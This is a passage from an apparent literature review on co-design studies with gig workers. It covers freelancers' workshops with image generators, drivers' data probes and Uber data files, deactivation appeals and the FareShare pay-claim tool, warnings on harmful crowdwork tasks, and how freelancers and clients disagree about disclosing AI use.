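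Imteyaz and colleagues also concede that it was awkward to have people criticise generative AI while using it, but argue that hands-on experience made their criticisms more concrete. They kept notes on their decisions during the thematic analysis, in which researchers group similar remarks under themes, but do not publish an account of their own expectations. Kubota and colleagues do publish one, in which the lead author admits to a generally positive view of AI in workshops and an early hunch that pictures would narrow the discussion, and describes looking for cases that contradicted the hunch.

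### How far the pictures shaped them

Several of the freelancers' groups produced similar pictures of people in charge and AI in the background. Imteyaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups shared the same values. The similarity could also come from their using the same image generator, which may draw "AI helping a team" in much the same way each time. The graphic designer had complained that AI tools might give different people almost the same image. Another possible cause is that all the groups had taken the tutorial and gone through the same three phases.

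Experiments give some reason for concern. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that some of the 60 participants, who were given an AI image generator for a visual design task, stuck more closely to an initial example than those without it and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The effect on the freelancers may have been smaller, because discussing working life in groups is a rather different task.

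Kubota and colleagues show how a picture can change what a group discusses. They asked 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum, in eight groups, to imagine future cities with digital signs. In one group, three people suggested using the signs for information in disasters. The facilitator added this to the prompt, but the resulting picture mostly showed roads, and the group went on to discuss traffic lanes. Another participant asked where the park had gone, and the recording contains nothing more from that person. Nobody had decided to drop disaster information or the park from the discussion.

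Pictures can also change people's minds for good reasons. Another museum group had suggested putting displays on bridges, guardrails and road surfaces. When they saw a picture of a city with all of these at once, they found it artificial and exhausting and said they would not want to live there. A list of the same ideas might not have provoked that reaction. All eight groups used pictures, so the study cannot show how the discussions would have gone without them. The facilitators also wrote the groups' prompts, whereas the freelancers wrote their own and probably lost fewer ideas in turning them into prompts.

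For future sessions, Imteyaz and colleagues recommend tools that turn a written description into a working interface. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this with 14 people using Figma Make. Participants got clickable designs for health apps within minutes, but three who asked for a chatbot got nearly the same one. One of the three had supplied a reference image and asked for a different kind of navigation, but the tool changed little more than a label. Participants ranked privacy third among six values, yet none asked for a privacy feature, perhaps because privacy is hard to see on a screen.

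Bhat and colleagues conclude that a finished design does not show which parts the participant wanted and which the software added. They suggest generating several versions before anyone refines one, and keeping every prompt. With freelancers, a moderator could also ask people to write down what they want before they see the first picture, and run a few groups with pen and paper. If those groups also put the AI in the background, the agreement would be much more convincing.

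### Complaints that better tools would answer

Some of the freelancers' complaints, such as that ChatGPT followed a script and had a poor grasp of a project's background, were largely about the limits of the software in spring 2024. Imteyaz and colleagues mention newer products that keep a project's context from one conversation to the next. But even an AI with more memory needs somebody to supply what a client said on the phone, or which examples make sense to learners in a particular town.

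Wrong guesses result partly from design choices. In the 2026 study by Bhat and colleagues, a participant complained that the tool had invented a rule for changing her activity goal instead of asking her what she wanted. The data scientist had made a similar complaint two years earlier. A more capable model may guess right more often, but its developers still have to decide when it should ask the user.

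Better AI tools could make over-reliance worse, because people have less reason to keep checking for mistakes as they become rare. Imteyaz and colleagues studied opinions, not how well teams work with AI, and they call for controlled comparisons. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (2026), a trial registered in June, will test how access to AI changes how workers collaborate with peers and supervisors. Its findings may help, although freelancers have no supervisors.

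A better model would not solve the trouble with clients either, since a client who forbids AI-written proposals will reject even a well-written one. Freelancers also have to show clients what they can do themselves, and *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that those who learn new skills through AI lack credible ways to prove them. A better model might help them learn faster, but it would not give them that proof.

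It is harder to tell whether the freelancers' wishes about who should decide depend on how well AI works. The virtual assistant did not want to rely entirely on AI to recruit teammates "currently, with the level at which" it works, so he might accept this from a better system. The project manager, discussing future tools, said she wanted to be "the one to make those decisions" about her projects and schedule, and did not say that this depended on how well the AI performed.

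## Redesigning algorithmic management with drivers' own data

Drivers in a design session cannot open the software that gives them work, try it and complain about the result, as freelancers can with ChatGPT. A driver has a few seconds to accept or decline a ride, knowing little more than how long it will take to reach the passenger and how other drivers have rated that passenger. She never sees the other rides the software could have offered her or learns why she was offered this one. Drivers know the software only by its effects, which makes it hard for them to redesign.

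Three studies dealt with this problem by having drivers work with their guesses about the algorithm, records of their own trips, or the list of data that Uber keeps on every driver.

### Starting from guesses

In a 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues worked with 24 US drivers, ten from a drivers' advocacy organisation and the rest from Reddit. Nineteen joined focus groups or gave interviews. Eleven of those nineteen and the other five drivers then took part in four design sessions, which each lasted about 90 minutes and paid $50.

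In the focus groups, the researchers showed drivers pairs of ride requests and asked which they would prefer. The requests first contained only what Uber's app displays, then added details that Uber could provide, such as how often the passenger cancels. This gave drivers concrete choices to argue about before the discussion moved on to health, stress, money and fairness.

The researchers turned the complaints from these groups into five prompts for the design sessions: how the app matches drivers with rides, how it offers bonuses, what happens after an incident with a passenger, how a driver can answer an accusation, and how drivers can judge their own work and well-being. With each prompt, they asked about drivers' "algorithmic imaginaries", meaning their beliefs about how an algorithm works and how it should work. For example, they asked how drivers thought the platform assigned rides.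 Drivers then split into three break-out groups for ten minutes, each with a facilitator who wrote their ideas on a shared online board. Since each session had three to five drivers, at least one group in each must have been a single driver talking to a researcher.

The drivers' guesses about matching varied widely. Seven thought Uber matched purely on the time needed to reach the passenger, while others suspected that it favoured highly rated drivers or matched at random. Uber's main bonus, the Quest, pays extra for completing a set number of rides within a set time, and different drivers receive different offers. The drivers disagreed about matching, but they all believed that these offers got worse the more they drove. One woman had tested this by staying off an app for a week, but she only sometimes came back to a better Quest.

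One driver proposed a "build your own Quest", in which drivers would choose conditions such as short trips, airport runs or late nights, and Uber would set the payment based on its demand forecast. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an incentive that workers and the platform set together, although Uber would still decide how much each combination paid. Other drivers wanted to switch Quests midway or receive the bonus in stages, because someone who completes 98% of the rides currently gets nothing. Another suggested that reminders to take a break should come with a guaranteed priority ride afterwards, which would help make up for the fares lost during the break.

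Some of the ideas reflect who took part. Several drivers wanted bonuses for loyalty, and 19 of the 24 had been driving for more than a year. Drivers who had just started might have been happy with offers that favour newcomers.

### How much drivers want to see

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that few drivers asked for full transparency. Some wanted to see a passenger's exact destination before accepting a ride, but more would have settled for the direction and rough length of the trip. One driver worried that showing destinations would make it easier to refuse rides to Chicago neighbourhoods that already suffer discrimination. The researchers call this partial disclosure "information translucency" and see it as a compromise that considers passengers and platforms as well as drivers.

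It may also be a sign of low expectations. Most of the drivers who favoured it had driven for more than two years, and the researchers suggest that they may have grown used to seeing less. Uber showed that it can do more in 2020, when it let drivers in California see destinations and control prices, which helped it avoid classifying them as employees. It withdrew these features after voters passed Proposition 22, which kept drivers as independent contractors. A design session should record what drivers want before they limit their requests to what Uber might accept.

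*Rideshare Transparency* (2024), which draws on Reddit posts and interviews with drivers in the north-eastern United States, goes much further and proposes that platforms regularly publish reports on individual rides, drivers' histories and the inputs and outputs of their algorithms. This is more than the drivers themselves suggested, but it is compatible with translucency, because a driver who has seconds to answer a ride request needs only the direction and distance, while checking whether an algorithm treats drivers fairly requires months of records.

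Many drivers in the 2022 study also wanted to pool their data to find out whether newcomers really get better Quests, and whether Uber sends longer trips towards the end of a Quest so that fewer people finish. The idea of pooling came partly from the researchers, who had offered "collective information sharing" as one of three example types of solution, along with platform features and separate apps. Many drivers would share figures such as earnings per mile but not their "special sauce", the times and places they had learned to favour. Three drivers feared retaliation, so they wanted anonymity and no access for the platforms. Two others thought platform staff should take part to answer questions.

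### Five displays of a driver's own work

In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues turned the Uber records of 12 Chicago drivers into what they call "data probes". They added public data on ride-hailing trips across the city so that drivers could compare themselves with others.

| Probe | What the driver saw | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | One recent day of the driver's movements on a map | Driver |
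| Hourly chart | Average fare per minute at each hour of the day | Driver and city |
| Calendar | Earnings and trips by day | Driver and city |
| Neighbourhood map | Pick-up and drop-off areas, coloured by fare per minute | Driver and city |
| Work planner | Predicted trips, earnings and costs for a chosen week | City |

Each driver met the researchers alone and first entered a typical week into the planner. The researchers then explained physical, psychological and financial well-being, and asked the driver to choose up to four personal advantages and four disadvantages in the job, such as owning a car or living far from busy areas. Next, the driver looked at an animation, hourly chart, calendar and map of their own data. The researchers started with easy questions, such as which days had paid best, and then asked about the reasons. After comparing these displays with the city's, the driver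 planned a new week and said which of the two plans was better.

The planner first estimates the number of trips:

trips per week = (60 ÷ average trip length in minutes) × share of time with a passenger × hours worked

The planner then multiplies the number of trips by the average fare. If trips last 15 minutes and cost $15, and the driver works 40 hours with a passenger in the car 55% of the time (the planner's default), the estimate is 88 trips and $1,320, before the platform's share and the driver's expenses. The average fare and trip length change with the hours and neighbourhoods the driver selects, but the 55% stays the same unless the driver changes it, so a quiet area with high fares can look better than it is.

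#### Reasons behind the pattern

Drivers already knew that late nights and certain neighbourhoods paid well. The hourly chart and the map prompted them to explain why they stayed away. One said he would feel anxious, and another feared that his daughter would lose her father. A third did not want people to lose access to rides because of where they lived, so he went wherever the app sent him. Software that only maximised income would not account for these reasons and would give all three drivers the same advice.

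Seeing the calendar corrected some drivers' memories of when they had worked. One man thought he had worked 15 days in June when he had worked 25. Another described Sundays as family days, but his calendar showed that he had worked half of them.

It also revealed that one driver stopped work during the slow hours from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. to look after his father. He had not chosen caregiving from the list of personal factors earlier, or mentioned it when he saw his hourly chart. A planner who saw only the trip data would probably conclude that he was avoiding weak demand, and might tell him to work those hours as soon as demand improved.

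#### What the records left out

Drivers who used several apps could explain gaps in their Uber data. One had earned nothing from Uber during certain afternoon hours in June because Lyft was paying a bonus then. Drivers also pointed out that their weekend runs from 4 a.m. on Friday to 4 a.m. on Monday, because weekend Quests cover that period. Few interviewers would think to ask about this, but a planner that uses the wrong hours for the weekend will put earnings under the wrong days.

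Other gaps were harder to fill. One driver said rude passengers affected his well-being far more than his hours did. Another wanted the planner to predict tips and the best time and place to start work. Zhang and colleagues warn that predictions about passengers' behaviour could lead drivers to avoid certain groups.

Most drivers did not change their plans after seeing the charts, often because they had children to look after or did not feel safe at night. Two considered earning less in exchange for fewer or different hours. Several experienced drivers saw little use in the planner for themselves, though two thought it would help beginners. A company that measured the tool only by higher earnings would miss most of these responses.

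#### What an animation can prove

Some drivers saw evidence of manipulation in their own movements. One recognised a trip that had taken him away from home when he wanted to finish for the night. Another said the animation showed that "this isn't my imagination", and that Uber kept sending him to places he wanted to avoid. Several complained that the app's destination filter, which is meant to find rides in a chosen direction, did not work.

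The animation could not show whether Uber was deliberately not honouring the filter, so Zhang and colleagues overstate its value when they write that it let drivers quantify when this happened. Each animation covered one day and showed where a driver went, but not which other rides were available, which drivers were nearby or what the software was designed to achieve. A broken filter, a shortage of passengers and a deliberate policy could each produce the same line on the map. The animation is still useful for finding a trip worth investigating and for letting a driver explain what was wrong with it.

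### Taking apart Uber's files

Under data protection law in Europe and the UK, drivers can ask Uber for a copy of their personal data. Uber's reply contains 26 spreadsheet files, with fields ranging from messages with customers to the latitude of each drop-off. In *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’*, Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues (2023) gave platform workers the schema for these files, which lists the tables and fields but contains nobody's actual data. They wanted to know whether workers could design a shared collection of data that did not depend on the platform.

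Eleven people took part, six from the United States and five from the UK. Six mainly delivered food and five mainly drove passengers. The researchers met them one at a time so that nobody would feel pressure to agree with the others. They discarded interviews with two other people because they could not confirm that the two were platform workers.

Participants began by sorting Uber's data categories into groups that made more sense to them and suggesting figures they would like to calculate. They then dragged together the fields needed for each figure on an online whiteboard and considered what might go wrong if someone combined those fields. In the third exercise, they decided who should be allowed to see each type of data. Finally, the researchers asked what kind of organisation could look after the data.

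Most of the figures concerned pay, such as average hourly earnings, time spent driving without a passenger or delivery, and the difference between what the customer paid and what the worker received. A courier who believed restaurants served her later because she was a woman wanted to check this against records of her waiting times. Another courier had seen drivers "go berserk" on the way to areas with higher prices, and thought shared data could help them spread out the work more safely.

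Others saw good reasons to keep data to themselves. One US courier had worked out how the app hid part of the pay, and would lose that advantage if everybody could see the full amount. A UK courier said that busy periods stop being profitable once everyone knows about them.

Participants disagreed most sharply in the exercise on access. One courier would show two of the 15 categories of data to union representatives and none to other workers, while a driver would share all 15 with other workers. Most people shared about a third with all workers, restricted a third to certain groups and kept the rest private. One would share some data only with drivers in other places, and another only with people nearby. They agreed most about customer-related data, such as cancellations and safety reports, which all but one were willing to share.

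Stein and colleagues conclude that workers need many small, adaptable data organisations instead of one large one. They base this on Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's political theory that people can resist a powerful opponent without agreeing among themselves. But the eleven participants worked separately and nobody asked them to compromise, so their designs would naturally differ. The opposing views on sharing with neighbours are a real conflict, though a meeting might have settled some of the smaller differences.

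The theory also affects how the researchers interpret what workers say, as in Imteyaz and colleagues' study of freelancers. One driver thought the platform should control the data because the platform owned it. The researchers treat views like this as a sign of the platforms' "hegemonic influence". The driver may be wrong about the law, but a study of what workers want should also count answers that the researchers dislike.

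The workers' proposals fall into six types: collective campaigning for changes by the platform, a blockchain service that connects drivers directly with customers, a wiki, a union that shares advice on social media, a new app, and extra features in the existing app. Stein and colleagues say many of these do not need the platforms' cooperation, but by their own comparison, only the blockchain service and the union on social media would be fully independent. The proposed wikis and new apps would need platforms to release more data.

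### Checking a suspicion about bonuses

In the 2022 sessions, drivers voiced a suspicion that Uber gives its most loyal drivers the worst Quests. The sessions also produced several remedies, some of which make sense whether or not the suspicion is true. Paying bonuses in stages, for instance, would help a driver who just misses the target.

In the 2023 study, one driver said that Quests kept him on the road during slow hours when he would otherwise have taken a break. His trip records added detail about the effects on him, but they could not show what Uber had offered other drivers. Workers using Stein and colleagues' method could specify which fields a comparison would need and who could see them, but would still have no data to compare.

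A proper test would need the Quest offers of many drivers in the same city over the same weeks, and how long and how often each had driven. Even that would show only a pattern in the offers, since Uber might have set them for reasons drivers had not considered.

Each method also excludes different people. A driver who is afraid of sharing her location history can discuss how bonuses ought to work, or sort a list of field names, without sharing any data. But the field names may put off people who are uncomfortable with spreadsheets. Stein and colleagues were impressed by how quickly participants understood the files, but they based their ratings of participants' data skills partly on these same tasks, and rated only one of the eleven as having low skills.

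A driver's own records are worth collecting for a planning tool, because people misremember their hours and leave out obligations that seem too obvious to mention. Researchers working on rules about fair treatment can start with a conversation and check the facts later.

### When the platform closes the account

One driver in the 2022 study had lost ten weeks of work after someone filed his background check incorrectly. He could tell Zhang and colleagues about it because he was driving again. The views of drivers who never regained access to the platform have to come from other sources, such as surveys, news reports and the organisations that represent them.

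Workers' demands are fairly consistent. According to Capital & Main's *Striking Back*, Uber and Lyft suspend drivers while investigating safety reports. Drivers want the companies to tell them what they are accused of, make clear which offences lead to deactivation, and let an independent body handle appeals. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry in India. The workers found it unfair to have only a chatbot to complain to, and wanted to reach a human within a fixed time. Kumar and Narayanan recommend that platforms keep a human involved in high-stakes decisions, and that the law give workers a right to an explanation and human review of critical automated decisions.

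Many of these workers believed that people, not software, were already making the decisions. A worker who thinks a manager locked their account may want a different person to review it, while one who blames an algorithm may accept any human reviewer. Interviewers should therefore ask workers who or what they think made the decision before asking who should review it.

Under New York City's recent rules, whether review comes before or after a driver is locked out depends on how serious the problem is. The trade newsletter The Rideshare Guy, in *Uber's NEW Deactivation Policies*, reports that companies there need a valid reason, must typically give 14 days' notice for less serious problems, and must accept an independent appeals process. A driver with a few late pick-ups would have time to respond, while the company could still act at once on an accusation of assault. That seems sensible, though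 a driver falsely accused of assault would still lose her income until the appeal.

In *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (April 2026), Uber promised decisions that are "fair, accurate, and transparent" and protect safety. Three days later, Rideshare Drivers United sued the company, alleging that it had ignored Proposition 22's requirement for an appeals process, as Wallace (2026) reports in *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*.

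#### How often appeals succeed

Estimates of how often deactivated drivers win their appeals differ widely. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey in New York in which 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process there, says it got drivers reinstated in 90% of the cases it opened, more than 4,000 in one year. The guild's president suggested that fraud might have affected the survey. Another possible explanation is that reinstated drivers have less reason to answer a survey about deactivation, and that an organisation can choose which cases to open.

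*Driven Out By AI*, a national survey of 727 deactivated drivers by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, calls the appeals process broken. The survey is good evidence of how appeals go wrong for these drivers, but it also cannot show how often they go wrong for drivers in general.

In Washington State, where the law gives drivers a right to appeal, 80% of drivers who qualified for a union's representation between July 2021 and December 2023 had their deactivations overturned. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) at one point presents this as the success rate for all appeals, but drivers who did not qualify may well have had weaker cases. Even so, the 80% rate suggests that platforms should have reviewed many of these deactivations more closely before locking drivers out.

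#### A tool for claiming lost pay

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues designed FareShare with this union over six months in 2024. A driver who wins can claim lost pay. The union adds up her earnings in the 84 days before the deactivation, divides by 84, multiplies by the number of days she was locked out and adds 12% interest. If she had earned $8,400, she could claim $3,000 before interest for a 30-day lockout.

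The calculation is simple, but collecting the figures was slow. Union staff took screenshots of 12 weeks of earnings on the driver's phone and typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. FareShare, which builds on an earlier tool called FairFare, retrieves the trip records after the driver links her Uber or Lyft account and produces a report for the union's lawyers.

During a three-month trial that ended in March 2025, 122 users linked 178 accounts. When the tool worked, it cut data collection from about 25 minutes to two or three, and preparing the report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Lawyers also used the location data to prove that a driver had made a trip the company left out. But 35 accounts, about a fifth, failed to transfer their data, and staff kept taking screenshots as additional evidence, so the union saved less time than it could have. The researchers did not test whether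 drivers won more cases or received more money.

Some drivers were also frightened when linking an account triggered a security email from Uber that named the wrong city. Others forgot to press the button that shared their records with the union, which left the lawyers without data. The staff wanted sharing to be the default, with a trusted representative explaining it in person. Default sharing would be easier, and drivers who come to the union for help will often agree to it.

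Nagaraj Rao and colleagues based the design on conversations with organisers and a lawyer, and report no interviews with drivers about consent. The drivers and couriers in the earlier studies disagreed strongly about who should see their data, and one courier would have let a union see only two of fifteen categories. The lawyers prefer a driver's entire ride history, but the claim needs only 12 weeks of earnings. Sharing only those 12 weeks by default, and asking drivers separately about the rest, would meet most of the union's needs and let each driver decide whether to share more.

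## Sessions with clients, platforms and regulators

FareShare's designers consulted a union, but many other researchers hear only from workers, who then have to guess what clients and companies would accept. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Design Tensions in Online Freelancing Platforms*, asked 22 Upwork freelancers to redesign how the platform supports their relationships with clients. The freelancers wanted specific feedback on their skills after each job, but saw no reason why clients would spend time writing it. The researchers could not check this with clients, because none took part in the sessions.

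Other parties control most of what workers want to change. For example, a task designer writes the warning on a disturbing task, the platform decides whether workers can filter such tasks out, and a regulator can require both the warning and the filter. Workers can explain what they need from each party, but they usually don't know what prevents that party from providing it.

### Joint or separate sessions

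Joint sessions give participants a chance to bargain. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an experiment in three German manufacturing firms with a simulated algorithmic management system. Workers, managers and members of works councils, which represent staff inside German companies, agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. But these workers were employees with representatives, and most platform workers have neither an employment contract nor a works council.

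The ILO's convention on platform work came out of joint bargaining on a much larger scale. EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026) describes a meeting of government, employer and worker representatives in Geneva, and Human Rights Watch reports that the conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Before the conference, Bot Populi's *From Recognition to Responsibility* had warned that such a negotiation was "bound to produce a compromise". The rule that platforms should review deactivations "as appropriate" reads like one. Even so, a weak rule that employers helped negotiate may help a locked-out driver more than a stronger rule that has only been proposed in research.

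Joint sessions are safer for workers when the managers or clients in the room have no power over them. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes two-hour workshops in which managers and workers discussed AI agents that could stand in for a manager. The researchers gave everyone dedicated turns, rotated the speaking order of managers and workers, and encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas. These measures make it harder for managers to dominate the discussion, but they can't stop a worker's own manager from holding a remark against her later.

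Two studies of platform work instead kept the groups apart and passed information between them. Qian and colleagues passed on selected anonymous remarks. In *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being*, Hsieh, Karger and colleagues (2023) told each group about relevant solutions and rankings from previous workshops. This lets a task designer respond to a complaint without learning who made it. But the researchers choose what to pass on, the first participants have nothing to respond to, and a worker who attends only once never hears the reply.

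### Warnings before harmful tasks

Qian and colleagues studied the warnings that crowd workers see before harmful AI safety tasks. Task designers have a lot of freedom over these warnings. Several of the same researchers had interviewed 23 task designers for an earlier study, *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025). They found that the designers relied on their own assumptions about what would harm people, and that many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data.

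For the co-design study, one researcher met each of the 29 task designers, crowd workers and platform representatives for about an hour. The three platform representatives, from two companies, were a product manager, an executive and an operations associate. Participants first described a task they had designed, completed or managed, and then their ideal warning. The researcher showed them mock-ups only after that, and these varied along three dimensions.

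| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the warning | A general label, such as "sensitive" | Category, type of media and keywords | Examples and a severity scale |
| Worker agency | No way to opt out | Informed consent | Control over each kind of content |
| Task designer agency | The platform's standard template | A warning the task designer customises | AI help with the warning |

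Everyone discussed specificity. The researcher then concentrated on worker agency with the workers and task designer agency with the task designers, and covered all three dimensions with the platform representatives. This matched people's experience, but it gave workers less opportunity to say how much freedom task designers should have, and some workers had strong views on that. One wanted task designers to face consequences for bad warnings, and another wanted platforms to review the information before workers saw it.

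The scale for task designer agency is also debatable, since a task designer who accepts an AI's wording arguably has less control than one who writes the warning. One mock-up showed task designers a message that 90% of similar tasks carried a warning about explicit or disturbing content. One task designer said such a figure would persuade them to add a warning. But if task designers generally warn too little, a tool that bases its suggestions on their past behavior will lead others to do the same. Another mock-up avoided this problem by basing its suggestion on what workers had reported about similar tasks.

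Several task designers feared that detailed warnings would put people off, while workers said they needed the details to decide what they could handle. General labels such as "sensitive" caused confusion. One task designer thought the word referred to private information about workers, and another thought of the nudity and violence warnings on Netflix.

Qian and colleagues recommend specific warnings and argue that these can also help platforms keep workers' trust. This is plausible, but they did not measure participation. A task designer could test the claim by posting two versions of the same task, one with a short warning and one with a detailed warning, and comparing how many people accept and finish each.

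#### Filters and the participant pool

The researcher showed workers a sign-up question about whether they would accept sensitive tasks, with a note that the platform could not fully guarantee to shield them. One worker thought anyone who answered no should never see such tasks again. Another saw explicit material so often that a general guarantee seemed unrealistic, but had been personally harmed by racist content and wanted platforms to enforce a more specific choice about it. The product manager said a sign-up question "gives the company or the employer some cover", and suggested that platforms also offer support.

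However, filters can reduce workers' income. Three workers preferred to read the warning on each task, because a filter might leave them with fewer tasks to choose from. One favoured filters for particular categories, and another would accept less work to protect their mental health. Filters also require people to know their limits in advance. One worker did not realise that they never wanted to see anyone injured until a task showed them a violent fight.

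One task designer expected most workers to turn the filters on, which could leave studies without enough participants. Another said that a broad "sensitive" filter would hide tasks that workers might not mind. Others needed a diverse group of workers, and a filter could remove the people whose judgement matters most. For example, if workers who have experienced racism avoid racist material, the people left to label it may be worse at recognising it.

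Among the platform representatives, the product manager wanted to reserve self-harm tasks for people with relevant expertise, which would shrink the pool of workers even more. The operations associate's company was exploring filters by topic, but would first need a large set of accurately labelled tasks. The executive suggested letting workers either answer a harmful question or do extra harmless ones for the same pay.

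Under the executive's proposal, workers who protect themselves would have to work longer to earn the same amount. The proposal would also need a good supply of harmless tasks, which platforms may not have. Qian and colleagues do not report any worker's response to it. In a joint session, a worker could have rejected the proposal or asked for better terms.

Filters by topic had some support in all three groups and seem the best starting point. It is still unclear whether they would shrink the pool of workers too much, because the task designers were predicting what workers would do and the workers were divided. A platform could find out by offering several filters and counting how many workers use each one.

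#### Stopping without losing pay

Even a good warning can't prepare everyone for everything in a task. One worker felt they had no choice but to finish a task that had become very stressful, and wished they could have skipped parts of it. Several thought that people who stop because of the content should be paid for the work they have done. Another cared less about the money but did not want to be penalized for stopping. A platform could follow one of these norms without the other, for example by paying for the completed part of a task but still counting the worker as unreliable.

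In their summary of the conflict, Qian and colleagues say that task designers prioritize full completion, while platforms prioritize preventing large numbers of people from abandoning tasks. But they give much less evidence for this conflict than for the one over filters. The task designer they cite on stopping early supported partial payment and would still use the unfinished data, and they quote none of the platform representatives on the subject. On this evidence, workers and at least some task designers are fairly close to agreement.

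They would still have to agree on how much to pay a worker who stops partway through a task. Suppose a task pays $10 for labelling 40 images and a worker stops after the fourth. Proportional payment would be $1, which is very little if the fourth image was disturbing enough to keep the worker awake that night. A guaranteed minimum would compensate that worker better, but some people might open tasks just to collect it. One worker raised a similar concern about compensation for inadequate warnings. Qian and colleagues, who gave priority to workers' accounts when the groups conflicted, recommend partial payment but do not say how platforms should calculate it.

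Separate sessions can also make people seem closer to agreement than they are. Workers wanted more money for harmful tasks, and several task designers were open to paying it. But one designer suggested that platforms charge only 2–5% more. Even 5% would add about 63 cents to the $12.50 an hour that one worker reported, while several workers wanted at least $30. Workers and designers would have noticed this difference quickly if they had met.

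### Speed dating with storyboards

Hsieh and colleagues studied broader problems in gig work and included people involved in public policy. They used a design method called speed dating, in which participants see a series of problems and possible solutions in quick succession. Researchers can try out many ideas this way without building any of them. Provocative ideas can also prompt objections that participants would not otherwise have thought to mention.

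The study involved 20 people in the United States, who earned $60 an hour, and ran eight workshops of 90 to 120 minutes. Eight gig workers attended two workshops, seven regulators and advocates attended three, and five platform employees attended the other three. Hsieh and colleagues often call the second group "regulators", but it included only one local councillor. The others included city and welfare officials, professors and a charity manager.

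Each storyboard had three pictures about a fictional worker. Renee drives passengers but lacks childcare, and Dave runs out of odd jobs for part of the year. Susan delivers food for restaurants that won't let her use the toilet. George receives a large medical bill after someone attacks him on a delivery, and Marianne sells goods on a site that reduces her earnings without properly informing her. Participants read a list of possible solutions, added their own, ranked them all and said who should be responsible.

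All eight workshops ranked recommending other work to Dave during the slow season as their top solution. All eight, including those with platform employees, held platforms at least partly responsible for unstable income, access to toilets and safety. Seven put banning deliveries to high-crime areas among their least favourite solutions, because it would cost drivers and restaurants money and add to the stigma of those areas.

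The groups disagreed about how much workers should do for themselves. Both worker workshops liked the idea of Dave doing his own long-term financial planning, while two regulator workshops and two platform workshops ranked it among the worst solutions. Regulators encouraged Marianne to join a strike. Hsieh and colleagues write that workers strongly resisted collective action, but the workers' rankings are less clear, since only one of their two workshops put striking among its least favourite options. Only workshops with regulators or platform employees ranked pooling savings for a strike among the worst.

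The platform employees also explained constraints that workers might not know about. One estimated that a single new feature could cost $650,000, mainly to pay three engineers for six months. Another concern was that the more a company treats workers like employees, the more easily the workers can argue in court that they are employees. A platform might therefore refuse even a cheap benefit. Lawmakers can reduce this problem, as Washington State did when it gave drivers sick leave and minimum pay while keeping them independent contractors.

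Separate sessions probably made the platform employees more candid too. In one workshop, a participant said that a company might offer childcare to "appease the general public or regulators or media", which would have been awkward to say in front of drivers. But no driver was there to question the $650,000 estimate. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that separate sessions prevented the groups from discussing their differences.

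Hsieh and colleagues averaged the rankings across workshops rather than people, so a session with one platform employee counted as much as a session with five workers. Workers made up 40% of the participants but had only a quarter of the weight in the averages. The separate rankings are therefore a better guide to what workers wanted.

### What freelancers and clients expect about disclosing AI use

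Freelancers and clients often have to work out for themselves whether a freelancer should disclose AI use. In March 2023, someone asked on Upwork's forum about the company's position on ChatGPT, and the discussion continued for almost a year before Upwork closed it. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* that the company still had no general guideline on AI use when they wrote the paper in 2025. Unlike the norms in the earlier examples, which apply mainly to platforms and task designers, the norms in this case apply to the person using AI.

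Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. The surveys found different expectations on the two sides.

| Question | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Is disclosure unnecessary? | 53.8% said yes | 40.7% said yes |
| Should freelancers volunteer the information? | 8.6% would do so | 25.9% expected it |
| Can freelancers use AI? | 65.6% thought so | 78.1% would allow it |

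The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the difference on disclosure was statistically significant. In the interviews, the most common approach, taken by 16 of the 41 freelancers, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they saw AI as an ordinary tool, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared disclosing it to telling your boss which software you use for email.

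Nearly two-thirds of freelancers also believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time, so they could take a client's silence as permission. But clients rated their confidence in spotting it at only 3.11 out of 5. A freelancer may therefore assume that a client knows about her AI use when the client does not.

#### When clients write a policy

Hwang and colleagues then showed policies from the surveyed clients to another 100 freelancers. The freelancers said they would follow the policies as they understood them, but they often misunderstood what the clients meant. They tended to think that strict policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended, and that permissive ones allowed less.

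When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought freelancers did not need to disclose using it, but about half of the freelancers thought they should volunteer this information. Clients wanted freelancers to admit any violation of a ban on AI, while freelancers often saw a ban as a reason not to disclose AI use. A ban may therefore make it harder for clients to find out about AI use.

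The clients' wording caused some of these misunderstandings. Some "no AI" policies still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work, and others told freelancers to use "common sense" without giving examples. The survey may overstate how often such misunderstandings happen in practice, because a freelancer who is unsure about a real policy can ask the client what it means. Still, the interviews suggest few freelancers raise the subject themselves.

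Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" to make the rules clearer. Minor AI use would need no disclosure, more substantial help would require a note or an explanation, and fully automated work might need approval in advance. This is more sensible than a single yes-or-no question, but freelancers and clients disagree about what counts as minor. Freelancers usually classed drafting emails as minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. All the clients classed generating ideas as major, but many freelancers thought it minor when they used AI only for early brainstorming. Before starting a job, a freelancer and client could each classify the same short list of tasks, then discuss any disagreements.

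## Turning what workers say into norms a system can follow

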